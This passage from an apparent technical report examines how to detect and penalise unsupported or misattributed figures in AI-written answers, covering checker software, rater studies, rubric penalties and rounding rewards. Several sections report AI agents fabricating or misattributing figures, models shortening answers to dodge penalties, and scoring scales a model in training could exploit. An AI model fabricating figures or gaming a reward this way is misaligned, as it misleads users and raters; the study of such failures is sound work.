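GPT-5 missed 11 percent of the plain replacements and Gemini missed 3 percent. The study's headline result, that accuracy dropped by up to 62 percent for leading commercial models, matches Gemini's result on hidden digits when the prompt included two worked examples. Gemini's accuracy fell 62 percentage points, from 85.0 percent on the original claims to 22.9 percent. This weakness hardly matters to a rater because chatbot answers rarely contain hidden digits.

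The false alarms matter more. Gemini rejected 17 percent of the true claims in their original wording, 39 percent after rounding and 56 percent when the number became a range. A developer who rewarded models based on verdicts like these would discourage sensible rounding.

Warning a model about altered numbers can make it reject more true claims. Aarnes and Setty added examples of altered claims to the prompt for a version of Gemini that reasons before answering. The model then caught 88 percent of the negative numbers, up from 59 percent, but accepted 63 percent of the unaltered true claims, down from 72 percent.

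A tool's score on one set of claims may not carry over to another. Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) entered a retrained Llama model in a fact-checking competition. Their paper, *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, reports a macro-F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.945 on claims set aside for validation, but only 0.42 on the competition's test claims.

The 0.945 also conflicts with the team's other figures. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the three verdicts, which the paper gives as 0.899, 0.930 and 0.823, and those average 0.884. The drop is large whichever number is right, so a developer should test a tool on answers from the model under review before relying on its published score.

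### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied unsupported numbers in papers by nine AI research agents. Each agent had run follow-up experiments to recent scientific work and written up the results as part of a benchmark, whose publishers had released the agents' working files. An LLM judge had failed 114 of the 135 papers on research integrity. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to see what had gone wrong, because commentators tend to call such failures fabrication.

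| Label | Figures |
|---|---|
| Traceable: the files give this value for what the paper describes | 158 |
| Misattributed: the files give this value only for something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, such as a setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported figures, 47 were misattributed. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers got the four-in-five figure mentioned earlier. The six missing figures may not be invented either, since some came from earlier literature and agents may have calculated others without saving them.

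One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, but in the files this number was a standard deviation from a different run. Another gave 0.9992 as its method's score, but that score belonged to the competing method. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

The obvious automatic test is whether the number appears anywhere in the files. It accepted between 87 and 95 percent of the unsupported figures, depending on the sample. The researchers therefore built a checker that also looks at context:

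1. It takes each figure along with the surrounding text, or with the row label, column heading and caption if the figure is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the figure. It ignores the agent's own prose and code.
3. It scores how well the words attached to each entry match the words around the figure.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
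5. It certifies the figure if the best score is at least 0.12 and no false value scores as high.

The score depends on the words that the two contexts share:

score = shared words / √(different words in both contexts together × words around the figure)

In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in the files under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", gave the match a score of 0.38, and certified the figure. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

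Counting shared words is a crude test of meaning. Suppose the words around the 310 km figure are "electric bus winter range" and the entry in the specification sheet reads "electric bus range mild". They share three of five distinct words, so the score is 3 / √(5 × 4), or 0.67. If no nearby false value matched anything, a checker using this score would certify the misattributed winter range. A rater should therefore look at any figure the conclusion depends on, even if software has certified it.

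The researchers compared their checker with the simple test and with an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same text and the same three best-matching entries as the human annotators. The table leaves out the 45 numbers that were not results.

| Method | Traceable figures accepted (of 158) | Unsupported figures accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
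| Checker that uses context | 49% | 13% |
| LLM verifier | 95% | 36% |

The checker certified 85 figures, and 78 of them (92 percent) were traceable. But after adjustment for the sampling, it certified only 23 percent of figures. The LLM verifier found far more of the traceable figures but accepted 19 unsupported ones, all misattributed, compared with 7 for the checker. The two methods agreed in accepting 52 of the figures that the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of those 52 were traceable.

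These results come from one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. When the first annotator relabelled 20 figures without seeing the original labels, only 75 percent of the labels matched, and every change was towards "misattributed". The true share of misattributed figures could therefore be somewhat higher.

The checker also needs result files, which a chatbot's answer doesn't have. Sources that a model supplies under a sourcing rule could replace those files, much as database entries do in Proof-Carrying Numbers. The checker would still need changes. It skips whole numbers, and the researchers tested it only on figures with at least two significant digits, which would exclude 12 of the 20 figures in the bus answer, including the winter range.

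### What an untraced figure means

Most of the figures that the checker did not certify were traceable, with an adjusted share of 57 percent in one sample and 72 percent in the other. If a set of answers contained 100 figures and the checker performed as it did in the study, it would certify 23, of which about 21 would be right. At the 57 percent rate, 44 of the other 77 would also be traceable. A rater who treated every uncertified figure as false would wrongly reject those 44 to catch 33 unsupported ones.

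The checker missed traceable figures for ordinary reasons that don't count against the figures. Some were in sentences that reported several numbers, so the matching words made up too small a share of the context. Some came from tables of similar results, where a false value matched equally well. For others, the best match was a log line.

This leads to a simple working rule:

- Certify a figure that the software traces to the right source.
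- Send every other figure to a person, as far as time allows.
- Never treat "not traced" as "false". If the person can't trace the figure either, discount it.

Some tools break this rule when they calculate a score. FASTFACT has a separate label for "not enough evidence" but counts claims with that label as unsupported, together with the refuted ones. A developer who uses such a tool should keep the original labels.

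Software helps the rater even if it certifies only a quarter of the figures. If it correctly certifies five of the 20 figures in the bus answer, the two errors must be among the other 15. Four random checks among those 15 miss both errors with probability 715 / 1,365, or 0.52, compared with 0.63 for four random checks among all 20.

The LLM verifier can help decide which uncertified figures the rater should check first. When it labeled one of these figures traceable, it was right 80 percent of the time, so the rater can start with the figures it rejected. Its verdict shouldn't be final, partly because it can depend on the choice of model. In the same study, a second LLM judge graded 30 of the papers with the same instructions and passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six.

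The share of certified figures can also help to compare models, though it is little help in judging a single figure. Across 99 papers, the checker certified on average 76 and 63 percent of the figures from OpenAI's two agents, but only 8 to 17 percent of those from each of the other seven agents. It had not been noticeably better at recognising traceable figures from one of the OpenAI agents than from the rest, so the gap is probably due to the papers rather than the checker.

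The original judge gave an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 almost as high an integrity score as one of the OpenAI agents, but the checker certified only 14 percent of the Claude agent's figures. The judge applied only two or three traceability tests to each paper. The researchers suspect that the agent's headline figures were right and that many of its other figures were harder to trace, but they would need more labelled figures to confirm this.

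### Explanations that mislead raters

Someone checking the remaining figures may want help from AI, and the form of that help makes a large difference. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were false. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT with its verdict, or both. A fifth group saw ChatGPT argue for and against the claim.

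Participants were right 59 percent of the time without help, 73 percent with passages and 74 percent with explanations. They took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages. These averages don't show separately how participants did when ChatGPT was wrong, as it was for 22 percent of claims.

| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
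|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People with a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. People who also saw the passages could have caught the mistake, but they got only 43 percent of these claims right and took slightly longer than people who saw only the passages. Showing people both sides prevented much of the harm from wrong explanations but also removed much of the benefit of correct ones.

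For someone choosing between these kinds of help, the average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If a is that share, explanations lead to more correct verdicts than passages when

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

This is true when a is above about 0.70. A current model could easily exceed that on ordinary claims, but it might not on the difficult figures that remain after software has certified the easy ones.

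Explanations also cause raters to make the same mistakes. Suppose three raters judge each claim independently and the majority decides. If they read a wrong explanation, each rater is wrong 65 percent of the time and the majority is wrong 72 percent of the time (0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35). If they read passages instead, each rater is wrong on the same claims 46 percent of the time and the majority 44 percent. Adding raters would therefore make the result worse if they all read the same wrong explanation.

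These participants used a model from 2023, but other studies found similar problems. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested AI fact-checks of political headlines. *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the AI was good at flagging false headlines, but its verdicts did not consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones.

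In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, wrong AI labels also misled online workers, but the workers were less confident when they made mistakes by relying on the AI. A developer could ask for a second opinion on low-confidence verdicts, although the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment were often fully confident in wrong answers.

### Evidence without a verdict

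The most relevant trial of AI-assisted rating is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, each with a reliable label of accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the rater's confidence.

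The AI rater was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, while individual people were right on 75.1 percent and a majority vote among several people was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences, about one in seven of the total, and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

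Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of assistance against no assistance, with different raters for each. On the 280 doubtful sentences, unassisted raters were right 69.3 percent of the time. Raters who saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 percent of the time. No other kind of assistance gave a statistically clear improvement.

Raters who saw only the AI's evidence were right 79.3 percent of the time when the AI's verdict was correct, compared with 71.3 percent for unassisted raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0 percent of the time, no worse than the 61.5 percent for unassisted raters. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85 percent of the time when the AI was correct, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence did not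 solve the problem of raters doing worse when the AI was wrong.

In a further round, the majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was right on 84.5 percent of the doubtful sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised raters without assistance brought overall accuracy to 90.3 percent, and showing them evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

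Developers should therefore show new raters the quoted evidence but not the AI's verdict, and retest any form of assistance as raters gain experience. The trial covered sentences of every kind, so its results might differ for figures alone. It also counted "unsupported" as inaccurate, which a rating process that follows the working rule should not do.

### Marks on doubtful figures

A tool can also mark the figures that may need checking. In the first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people compared cars using an AI search tool, and everyone who received the wrong cargo figure chose the wrong car. In the second, 120 people also compared cars with an AI search tool. One group saw a measurement marked in red if the model had assigned it a probability of 50 percent or less. Another group also saw the other measurements marked in green, and a third saw no marks.

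In the final choice, where the tool's first reply was likely to be wrong, 26 percent of people who saw no marks chose the right car. Red marks alone raised this to 53 percent, and red and green marks together raised it to 58 percent. The marks worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people with marks who began with a single question comparing both cars, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question in the final choice. Only 5 of 24 did so in the previous choice, where the first reply was usually right.

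The experiment's design favoured the marks. The researchers supplied the model with correct measurements for every query except the first one in the final choice, so the doubtful figures were usually marked red and a second query usually corrected them. Outside the experiment, a second query may return the same wrong number. A model can also assign a high probability to a misattributed figure, because that number may appear many times in its training data. The experiment used GPT-3. Over 40 percent of participants who saw the marks still chose the wrong car.

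A rating tool could use such marks to decide which figures raters check first, as long as raters don't treat an unmarked or green figure as verified. The tool should mark a figure green only if software has traced it to a source.

### Time and cost per figure

None of these studies reports a full price per figure, but we can estimate the rater's time from two of them. The last column uses a wage of $15 an hour, the median in the survey of American data workers described earlier.

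| Study | Help given to the rater | Minutes per item | Labour cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | 2.5 | $0.63 |
| Si and colleagues | AI explanation | 1.0 | $0.25 |
| Si and colleagues | Both | 2.7 | $0.68 |
| Jain and colleagues | None, all sentences | 2.4 | $0.60 |
| Jain and colleagues | AI evidence, doubtful sentences | 4.1 | $1.01 |

In the two rows from Jain and colleagues, the assisted raters had harder sentences, so the comparison doesn't show that evidence slows raters down. It suggests that the figures left for people to check will take longer than average, and a developer who allows three minutes for each may need to allow more.

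The cost of using these tools depends mostly on how many model calls and searches they make. Wan and colleagues give formulas for several tools. If the bus answer has 20 sentences with one figure each, and the tool makes one search per figure, SAFE needs at least 100 model calls and 20 searches. FASTFACT can extract all the figures in one call. If it accepts half of them from memory, it needs 11 calls and 10 searches in total. Searching for every figure is safer and takes 21 calls and 20 searches. Jain and colleagues' method of running the AI rater 50 times per figure would take 1,000 runs here, although a developer could probably estimate confidence from fewer.

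## Scoring rules that penalise unsupported precision

A check affects training only if its result changes the score. WebGPT's marks for unsupported claims did not change the score. A rating process therefore needs a written criterion that turns the result of each check into points.

### Writing the criterion

A poor criterion might read "10 points: figures are accurate and specific". It scores accuracy and specificity together, so raters can't tell what to give an answer whose figures are specific but wrong. It doesn't specify what to check the figures against. It also rewards decimals even when nothing supports them.

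In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the term "ungrounded verification" for a criterion that asks for a check but gives no reference value, source, tolerance or procedure. In their example, the task is to compute the totals of 30 invoices, and the criterion is "10 pts: Totals are correct." The wording is clear, but one grader might recompute all 30 totals while another glances at three.

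Ungrounded verification is easy to overlook. The researchers took 60 expert-written rubrics and introduced one kind of defect at a time into about half the criteria. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect, if there was one. It was right in 56.7 percent of all cases, but in none of the 60 cases of ungrounded verification. The experiment tested rubrics rather than the scores they produce, so it doesn't show how far graders would disagree. But it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a language model to find this defect when proofreading a rubric.

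A usable criterion for figures could read as follows:

1. A figure is supported if the answer quotes a passage that gives it for the same thing, date and unit, or calculates it from supported figures.
2. The figure may have fewer digits than the passage, if the rounding is correct, but not more. A calculated figure may have no more digits than its inputs justify.
3. If you cannot tell whether a figure is supported, mark it "unconfirmed" and score the answer as if the figure were absent. Do not go by how plausible it looks.
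4. If the passage gives another value or refers to something else, mark the figure "contradicted". Score the answer as if it were absent, and deduct the stated penalty.

Existing rubrics contain parts of such a scoring rule. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in company finance, checks whether an answer "anchors time-sensitive data to a specific date or period" and names its data provider. Raters can grade this easily, but a model can write "Bloomberg" beside an invented figure, so they still need the source passage. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes software that writes rubrics for financial research. One of the analysts who reviewed its rubrics praised them for stating how far a figure may be from the reference value, which expert-written rubrics often left out.

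### Discounting, deductions and caps

A developer can penalise unsupported figures by removing any credit they earned (discounting), deducting a fixed number of points for each one, or capping the score of the whole answer.

Suppose the bus answer now properly supports 18 of its 20 figures. The other two are the winter range, for which it cites the specification sheet that gives 310 km in mild weather, and the maintenance saving, for which it cites nothing. A second, more cautious answer gives the same costs but no figures for winter range or maintenance, and advises the council to get them before buying. The table shows how both answers score under a rubric invented for this example.

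| Part of the rubric | Points available | Bus answer, all figures accepted | Bus answer, discounted | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and energy costs | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Winter range | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintenance costs | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendation that follows from the figures | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Clear writing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 | 70 |

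If the rater notices both faults, the scores under each rule are:

| Rule | Bus answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 |
| Discounting | 40 | 70 |
| Deduction of 5 points per unsupported figure | 90 | 70 |
| Cap of 50 points | 50 | 70 |

Discounting an unsupported figure removes the credit it earned, so nobody has to set the size of a penalty. Discounting an unsourced figure about the history of the town's buses would barely lower the score, while discounting the maintenance saving would also remove credit for the recommendation that depends on it. It is hard for a rater to judge an answer while ignoring parts of it. Software could help by deleting the unsupported figures before a second rater scores the answer.

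A deduction is easier to apply, and ten unsupported figures lose more points than one. But it can easily be too small. The two faulty figures gained the bus answer 30 points over the cautious one, so even if the rater notices both, the deduction has to exceed 15 points per figure. Raters can also deduct several times for a single mistake, for example when a wrong diesel consumption carries through to the fuel bill and the energy saving. The analyst who reviewed *FinAutoRubric* noted the lack of "carry-forward credit", meaning credit for a later step calculated correctly from an earlier wrong figure. Raters can avoid the problem by deducting only for the original mistake.

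A cap suits answers that one wrong figure can make useless or dangerous, such as a drug dose. Ordinary rubrics handle these badly because other points make up for the failure. For each of the 60 expert rubrics, Aich and colleagues calculated how much of the score an answer could keep after failing one core requirement and meeting all the others. In the worst case for each rubric, the average was 95 percent. (A panel of simulated experts decided which requirements were core.)

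Once one invented figure has triggered a cap, a second adds no penalty, so the cap should apply only to figures on which the conclusion depends. *FinReportBench* (2026), which grades financial reports, gives zero to a report that nobody can open or read, but it also reduces some points proportionally. If a report earns only half of the points for looking like institutional research, its points for finer details count half. A developer could similarly scale the points for a recommendation by the share of its key figures that have support.

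### How large a penalty has to be

So far the rater has noticed every fault, but a rater with four checks for 20 figures won't. If the rater picks figures at random and catches 70 percent of the wrong ones checked, the probability of catching any particular wrong figure is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Suppose a wrong figure earns g points when nobody notices it and costs L points when someone does. The average gain from inventing a figure is

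0.86g − 0.14L

Inventing figures therefore pays unless L is greater than about 6.1g (0.86 / 0.14).

Discouraging guesses requires a higher penalty, because some guesses are right and earn the reward g. If a guess has an even chance of being right, and p is the probability of catching a wrong figure, the penalty L must exceed (2 − p)g / p.

| Figures checked | Chance of catching a wrong figure | L needed to deter pure invention | L needed to deter an even-chance guess |
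|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 0.07 | 13.3g | 27.6g |
| 4 of 20 | 0.14 | 6.1g | 13.3g |
| 12 of 20 | 0.42 | 1.4g | 3.8g |
| 20 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.4g | 1.9g |

These formulas assume that a caught figure also loses the g points it earned. If the rater deducts points but leaves those g points in place, the deduction has to exceed g / 0.14, or about 7.1g. Each faulty figure in the bus answer gained 15 points, so the deduction would have to be more than 107 points per figure on a 100-point scale.

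A cap is no better if it depends on the same four checks. The bus answer passes them with probability 0.74, as calculated earlier. Even if the rater gave it zero whenever it failed, its average score would be 74, still above the cautious answer's 70.

Very large penalties also discourage true figures when the checks raise false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, described earlier, rejected 17 percent of true claims in their original wording. If a developer used such a model to check every figure but kept L at 6.1g, a true figure would lose 0.21g on average (0.83g − 0.17 × 6.1g), and the model being scored would do better by leaving it out.

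Discounting depends less on detecting bad figures because a figure gets no points until the answer supports it. The rater can see, without using a check, that the maintenance saving has no source. Discounting it removes 15 points for maintenance and 30 for the recommendation. This leaves the bus answer with 55, below the cautious answer's 70, even if the rater never opens the specification sheet.

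The model could respond by inventing a source. If the rater only discounts the figures whose sources are caught as inventions, inventing one still gains the model 0.86g on average, so rule 4 of the criterion adds a deduction, L. This deduction can be small if software opens the sources and looks for the quoted passages. If the software caught 90 percent of invented quotations, any L above 0.11g would be enough to remove the average gain.

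### How existing benchmarks score figures

Some benchmarks count fabrication separately from other faults. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* sorts the failures of research agents into 14 categories, based on about 1,000 reports. The largest category is "strategic content fabrication", which means making up plausible methods, data or cases to look rigorous. It accounts for 18.95 percent of failures, which is not the share of reports that contain fabrication, and the study doesn't give the number of fabrications that were figures.

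Scoring failures such as fabrication separately can show differences between models that a general score misses. Kimi K2, which wrote the essay on Duan's returns, passed 66.59 percent of the benchmark's checklist items, and Google's Gemini agent passed 63.01 percent. On a 100-point measure of failures in writing the report, which include fabrication, Kimi scored 20.28 and Gemini 89.80.

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores a set of documents and reports what it finds. A program that uses no language model scores each report's "numeric groundedness". It extracts every number from the report, converts it to a standard form (so that $1.5M becomes 1500000) and looks for it in the cited sources, starting with the nearest.

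| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence, list item or table row | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the sentence cites nothing | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the sentence cites nothing | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section of the report or in the agent's research log | 0.5 |
| In another source in the section, although the sentence cites a different one | 0.4 |
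| In another source in the report, although the sentence cites a different one | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, and the cited source cannot be opened | 0.1 |
| Nowhere, and the source can be opened or there is no source | 0 |

The report's score is the average over all its numbers. In the bus answer, 12 of the 20 figures could appear in a source, and each would score 1.0 if its source were beside it. These include the winter range, even though it is misattributed. The maintenance saving and the seven calculated figures would score 0 because no source contains them, even though the calculations are correct. The average would be 12 / 20, or 0.60.

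Jia and colleagues add a separate test to catch misattribution, in which an LLM judge compares the meaning of each claim with its source. Their example of misattribution is a report that says revenue grew by 15 percent but cites a source in which the number of users grew by 15 percent.

The scale would also create odd incentives if a developer used it as a training reward. An invented link that doesn't open scores 0.1, which is more than the 0 for honestly giving no link. An invented number scores 0 the first time it appears but 0.5 when a later section repeats it. These scores may be reasonable for measuring reports, as the researchers intended, but a model in training could exploit them.

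Comparisons between systems can also depend on the scale. Across four tests, 76 to 84 percent of Nomad's numbers were grounded, compared with 22 to 33 percent for OpenAI's o3-deep-research and 11 to 21 percent for the open-source GPT Researcher. But on the weighted score, o3-deep-research beat Nomad in three of the four tests.

In other benchmarks, figures count for only a small part of the score. Jia and colleagues score report quality by having an LLM judge tick the statements that apply, and "Makes unsupported quantitative claims" deducts 2 points. A section loses 2 points whether it makes one such claim or ten, and can regain them by showing a clear causal chain. *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, bases 80 percent of the score for open-ended reports on an expert rubric and 10 percent each on citation consistency and source quality. It counts a citation that nobody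 can open as unsupported, but a report with no valid citations could still score 80 percent.

ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for research agents, gives some criteria negative points for faults such as misinformation. According to *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), the grader adds all the points, including negative ones, and divides by the total positive points available. An answer that earns 80 of 100 positive points and triggers a 10-point penalty would score 70 percent. Avoiding a fault earns no points, so a penalty for invented data can't raise the score of an answer that has no data.

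### Whether LLM judges apply such criteria reliably

LLM judges tend to favour specific detail, which an invented figure can supply. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists "concreteness" as a bias, meaning a preference for specific details such as numerical values and complex terms. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), specificity predicted judges' choices between two answers about 64 percent of the time, with judges favouring the more specific answer. This doesn't prove bias, because the more specific answer may often be better.

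An experiment with images gives clearer evidence that plausible detail can mislead a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge the same answers with and without a supporting explanation. The answers were to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures.

On average, adding a plain explanation raised the miss rate from 57.6 to 70.3 percent. An explanation packed with information raised it by 14.4 percentage points. Generic text with no information about the question did not have this effect, so the content of the explanation seems to matter. On charts, probably the closest of these tasks to checking a figure, a plain explanation raised the miss rate by 8.2 points.

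The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when they saw explanations, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change. Warning the judges or having them solve the question first gave limited protection, which varied by model. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so the choice of judge matters.

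LLM judges do better with criteria that leave little room for interpretation. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three models apply 14,450 yes-or-no criteria to financial reports, with ten reports for each question. The models agreed on all ten reports for 25.5 percent of the criteria, which was a strict test because disagreement on one report was enough to fail a criterion. In a smaller sample, the three models agreed on 85 percent of individual verdicts. When the models were unanimous and three financial analysts were also unanimous, the two groups gave the same verdict 98.67 percent of the time.

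Agreement between a model and an analyst doesn't show that the figures were true. The criteria covered comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. Both can agree that a report states a company's revenue growth without either of them looking it up.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores the reasons judges give. It also cites earlier work in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not support. A developer can have the judge quote the words it relied on and have a person review a sample of the quotations.

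*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives its LLM judge notes from a specialist on what a good report for each task should contain, because a judge may miss errors that only a specialist would recognise. The method also traces uncited claims back to sources cited earlier in the report. But it doesn't verify claims for which it finds no source, so unsourced figures would need a separate scoring rule.

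No published study appears to have scored the same answers with and without a criterion for unsupported figures. The case for the criterion therefore rests on the incentive calculation and on training experiments that changed the reward for all kinds of claims.

### Keeping answers from becoming vague

Those experiments also support the main objection to penalties, that models learn to say less. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that depended only on whether its statements had support. Its grounding score rose from 0.214 to 0.412, but its coverage of the content a good answer needed fell from 0.459 to 0.334. A model from another family began writing much shorter answers within a few training steps, since a short answer has fewer sentences that could be unsupported.

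*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem and two attempts to fix it. The researchers first rewarded the model when an LLM judge found its answer more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, possibly because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred shorter ones. They then rewarded the model in proportion to its number of claims, up to the number in the original answer. Answers became more detailed but less accurate.

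Training can make a model's answers both more detailed and more accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that one version of its model, trained with a heavy weight on detail, made 88 percent more factual claims than the original model, and its precision was 22 percentage points higher. However, some of the extra claims were less relevant.

A small fixed penalty, ε, for each claim is one defence against such padding. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives a correct claim 1 − ε and a wrong one −ε. A claim with probability c of being right therefore scores c − ε on average, so the model gains only from claims where c exceeds ε. This rule needs a correct verdict on every claim, which a rater with four checks can't supply.

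Another option is to penalise vagueness. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which concerns image captions, allows a certain number of hedges and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one beyond that, so five extra hedges reduce the reward by about 39 percent. This could do harm if applied to figures, because "about $12 million" may be more honest than an exact amount. The penalty should apply only to phrases that give no information, such as "costs may vary".

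The better remedy is to give points for supported figures that the question calls for. In *From Refuse to Richness*, only the reward that combined grounding with a list of required content improved on the original model in both model families, on grounding and on tasks outside the training set. That reward also gave some credit to answers that covered the content well but contained an unsupported sentence.

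A rubric writer can draw up such a list before seeing any answers. It should include only figures that the model could find. If the bus rubric required the maintenance saving from the neighbouring town's trial, which never took place, it would again encourage the model to invent a figure. The rubric could instead ask for maintenance costs from any fleet's accounts, which the model could take from a real source.

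With the bus rubric, a vague answer that electric buses "cost more but can save money over time" would earn at most the 10 points for clear writing. Under discounting, the faulty answer gets 40 and the cautious one 70. If the cautious answer added the real winter range and its source, it would get 85.

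## Rewarding models for rounding to what they know

Under the bus rubric, a model can either give a figure with support or leave it out. But a model with no grounds for writing "4,732" may often have good grounds for "about 5,000", which tells the reader more than leaving the figure out. Grain size is how coarsely a figure is stated, from "4,732" to "about 4,700" to "about 5,000". A developer who wants models to choose grain size well needs a score that is highest when it matches the precision the model can support.

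### Informative or right

A coarse estimate is more likely to be right but less informative. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) measured how people weigh this trade-off by asking participants in three studies to rank estimates of uncertain quantities in order of preference. The rankings fitted a model that adds accuracy and informativeness together, so greater informativeness can make up for lower accuracy.

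In one of these studies, participants compared two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They also learned the correct number, 159. Ninety percent preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the right number.

That preference is reasonable, since the first estimate misses by only nine countries and the second is of little use. But these participants could see how small the miss was. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) point out that a forecaster gets credit immediately for being informative, but gets credit for accuracy only once the true value is known. With an unverifiable figure, the true value may never be known, in which case the rater can reward only precision.

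People also overrate their own precision. In one study, 43 people gave ranges that they were 95 percent sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The ranges contained the right answer 43 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent, the typical participant would have needed to make every range 17 times as wide.

*Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) reports experiments in which people could choose how precise to make their answers. Those who knew little often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence justified, because a coarser one would have given the listener too little information. When "don't know" was an option, some chose it to avoid this conflict. A scoring rule for models should therefore give a higher score for omitting an answer than for guessing badly.

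### An early score for coarse answers

Tests of language models usually accept an answer at only one level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced a method called GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels", which gives each question several correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. The paper applied it to about 12,000 questions. If the question were when Barack Obama was born, "August 4, 1961" and "1961" would both count.

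GRANOLA gives two scores. An answer is accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness depends on the level it matches, with 1 as the finest:

informativeness = e^(−λ × (level − 1))

The developer chooses λ, which sets how fast the credit falls. With λ = 0.5, the first three levels earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

The researchers found that models seldom round unless made to. They asked ChatGPT several times when the professor Mark Bils was born, and it gave three different dates, all in the correct year, 1958. They then had Google's PaLM 2 models answer each question several times and state what the answers had in common. Accepting coarse answers raised the measured accuracy of these combined responses by nearly 20 percentage points, compared with about 5 for ordinary responses.

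GRANOLA's informativeness score would have a serious flaw as a training reward. A wrong answer earns 0, the same as "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Yona and colleagues also caution that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could say "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

### Keep, coarsen or omit

A score with a penalty closes that gap. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, describe a system that edits a finished answer claim by claim:

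1. It splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It writes a coarser version of each claim.
3. It estimates from the available evidence how well supported each version is.
4. It keeps the original claim if the estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise it uses the coarse version, if that clears a threshold of its own, or omits the claim.

To judge the result, the researchers give 1 point for a supported claim in its original form and 0.6 for a supported coarse one. An omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported one scores −1 in either form.

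These points imply a rule for choosing. Let f be the probability that the fine version is supported, and c the probability that the coarse version is. The average scores are

fine: f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1

coarse: 0.6c − (1 − c) = 1.6c − 1

omitted: 0

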